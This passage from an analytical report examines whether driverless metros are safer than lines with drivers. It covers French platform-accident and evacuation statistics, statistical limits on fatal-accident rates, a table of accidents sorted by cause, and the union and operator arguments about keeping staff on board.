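Falls at the platform edge became much rarer, but most of the change came too early for driverless trains to be the cause. Falls between train and platform had already dropped from 128 to 82 per billion trips by 2021, and both conversions began carrying passengers without drivers in 2022. New platform doors and changes in the reporting rules, which the regulator clarified in 2019 and 2021, probably contributed to the recorded drop. Old counts also change because operators keep checking their data. STRMTG first published 477 victims for 2019, while Fasquel gives 575.

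Safety figures look worse in the first months after a line becomes driverless. STRMTG's *Rapport annuel 2022 sur le parc, le trafic et les événements d'exploitation* (2023) records more platform accidents per trip on GoA4 lines in 2022 than in 2021. Evacuations also rose, most steeply on lines without drivers. The regulator linked this to the two conversions and the new line in Rennes, because passengers need time to adapt and engineers need time to remove faults. By 2024 the evacuation rate had fallen again. American metros had the same early peak in the 1970s, with drivers on board.

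Accident counts from two converted lines could separate the effect of platform doors from the effect of removing drivers. Paris Line 1 installed platform doors before it removed its drivers, so its accidents fall into three periods: open platforms, doors with drivers, and doors without drivers. Lyon Line B became driverless without platform doors. However, the regulator's annual reports group lines by grade of automation and do not give counts for each line.

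Even with those counts, data from one line could reveal only large changes. Suppose a line carries 60 million passengers a year and matches the French average of 0.22 victims per million trips. It would have about 13 victims a year, or about 40 in three years. In a comparison of the three years before and after a conversion, the number would have to fall by about 40% or rise by about half to be distinguishable from chance. At the French rate, the line would have about one accidental death every 11 years, which is too few to measure the conversion's effect on deaths.

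### How much can zero deaths prove?

Collisions and derailments that kill passengers are rarer still. When no fatal accidents have occurred, the usual method is to estimate how high the true rate could be without making that surprising. If three fatal accidents were expected in a period, the chance of seeing none would be about 5%. After *N* billion passenger-kilometres without a fatal accident, the 95% upper limit on the rate is therefore about 3/*N* per billion passenger-kilometres.

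French passengers made about 19 billion metro trips from 2015 to 2024. If 43% of those were on driverless lines, as in 2024, that is about 8.2 billion trips. This is an overestimate, because there were fewer driverless lines at the start of the period. Assuming an average trip of 5 km, those trips add up to 41 billion passenger-kilometres. The upper limit is then 3/41, or about 0.07 fatal accidents per billion passenger-kilometres.

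The same calculation for French lines with drivers, including the RER, gives about 15.3 billion trips, 77 billion passenger-kilometres and an upper limit of 0.04. This limit is lower than the one for driverless lines only because people travelled further on lines with drivers. Neither group had a fatal accident of this kind, so the French record cannot show which is safer.

The Office of Technology Assessment's 1976 rate of about one death from train control faults per billion passengers is of limited use as a benchmark. The limit for French driverless lines is 0.37 fatal accidents per billion trips. If each accident killed three people, the limit would be 1.1 deaths per billion trips, about the same as the old American rate. One accident can kill more than three people, as at Fort Totten, where nine died. The French lines may well be much safer than American metros were in the 1970s, but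 ten years without a fatal collision is not enough to prove it.

European main-line railways are a stricter benchmark, since they have much longer records. They had about one fatal collision or derailment per billion train-kilometres in 2016. To show with 95% confidence that driverless metros do no worse, operators would need about 2.8 billion train-kilometres without such an accident. French driverless lines would take 57 years to run that far at their 2024 traffic level.

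The world's driverless metros could cover 2.8 billion kilometres much sooner than the French ones. Their lines are about 17 times as long in total, so they would need a little over three years if trains ran as often as in France, and less than seven at half that frequency. But a complete count of accidents is missing, and because most of the network is in China, a count without Chinese figures would be of limited use.

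Counting only deaths also misses serious accidents such as the collisions in Osaka in 1993 and Kuala Lumpur in 2021, which each injured dozens of people or more. Injuries happen often enough to compare within a reasonable time, if operators agree on what to count.

### The accidents by cause

The table sorts the main accidents and incidents described earlier by what went wrong. They are not a random sample, so the number in each row does not show how common each cause is worldwide.

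| What went wrong | Driverless lines | Lines with drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Driving or braking equipment failed, and no backup stopped the train in time | Osaka 1993, Miami 2008, Yokohama 2019 | Fremont 1972 |
| Signalling let one train into another's path | None | Fort Totten 2009, Hong Kong 2019 (test) |
| People drove or directed a train or vehicle wrongly | Island Gardens 1987 (test), JFK 2002 (test), Docklands 2009, Kuala Lumpur 2021 | San Francisco 1975 |
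| Danger at a door or platform edge | Shanghai 2022, Sydney 2025 | New York 2026 |
| Earthquake | Tokyo 2021 | None |
| Cause not established when the minister reported it | Docklands 1991 | None |

None of these accidents was a collision between two trains running automatically on a driverless line. In Kuala Lumpur and in the Docklands collision of 1991, one train was under manual control. The JFK derailment, the Kuala Lumpur collision and both Docklands cases in the manual-driving row happened while people were doing a job that the automatic system normally does.

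Manual driving is becoming more common on French driverless lines. Fasquel reports a significant rise since 2020 in the number of times staff had to take over per million train-kilometres, and suggests that ageing equipment and faults in newly installed systems are responsible.

The first row is the best evidence in the table for keeping a driver, because a driver might have braked in time. However, the operator on board at Fremont did not prevent the overrun.

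### Are staff on board worth having?

Transport unions argue that accident counts miss what staff do. John Samuelsen, international president of the Transport Workers Union, told the Associated Press that automation is "a catastrophe waiting to happen". His main fear is that passengers will have to evacuate themselves beside an electrified third rail (McMurray, 2026, *Some US transit systems weigh whether to run trains without a human*).

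French experience makes this look less likely but does not settle the matter. From 2016 to 2024, operators recorded about 1,530 evacuations between stations on lines with and without drivers, and judged that 20 went badly. Ten people were hurt and nobody died. In 2024 staff organised about seven evacuations for every one that passengers began themselves, and they organised more on lines with drivers than on driverless lines.

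But a fault on an automated line can strand many trains at once. In Toulouse on 1 February 2024, a train missed a station and a passenger pulled an evacuation handle, and as a result more than 1,000 people had to be evacuated from eight trains. That December, a computer failure in Lille forced another eight trains to be evacuated. STRMTG had begun studying mass evacuations from automatic metros in 2019. The figures show that evacuations usually go well when staff come to help, which does not resolve Samuelsen's worry about a line with too few staff to send.

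The critics also point to near misses. If a driver sees a stopped train and brakes in time, as two did near Rosslyn in 2005, there is no accident to record. French rules require operators to report a near-collision if every safety barrier has failed. A driver who brakes in time could count as a barrier that held, so the event might go unreported.

Some of these rescues are recorded. On 14 March 2024 a driver in Marseille reported mud coming through the tunnel roof. Minutes later another member of staff reported that a drill from tramway works above had broken through and reached the track bed. An obstacle bar on an unattended train would have detected the drill only on contact. Marseille plans to automate both its metro lines, so it will need another way to detect warning signs like the mud.

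Operators reply that staff also cause accidents. Vance Tsuda, project director of Honolulu's driverless line, told McMurray that a person is far more likely than the system to overlook an open door and clear a train to leave. At Belleville station in Paris on 16 October 2024, a train moved off with a woman's coat and skirt caught in its doors because the driver had not made the required check. Passengers stopped the train by pulling the emergency handles.

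Tsuda also said that automation had not caused any crashes or injuries in Honolulu. But the line has been open for only three years, and a short clean record is little evidence about rare disasters, as was true of the first driverless lines.

UITP's argument that automation is safer "by definition" is weaker than Tsuda's. Drivers do make the mistakes it lists. *Insights from Railway Professionals* (2025) cites an estimate that drivers of passenger trains pass red signals at a rate of one in 43,000, and such errors have become more frequent on French lines with drivers. But many lines with drivers already have train protection, which brakes a train that passes a red signal. UITP also accepts that the advantage applies to lines where a computer drives and a driver watches. Its argument is therefore strongest when driverless lines are compared with older lines that lack train protection.

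The dispute is partly about where staff should be. UITP expects drivers to leave their cabs and move among the passengers, and RATP Dev says a driverless metro needs "a visible and reassuring human presence". Washington's chief executive told McMurray that a driverless Red Line would still need people to respond to emergencies. But *Impacts of Unattended Train Operations* found that automation could cut staff numbers by 30% to 70%. An operator that keeps the freed staff to patrol the line, as Vienna intends, does not save their wages.
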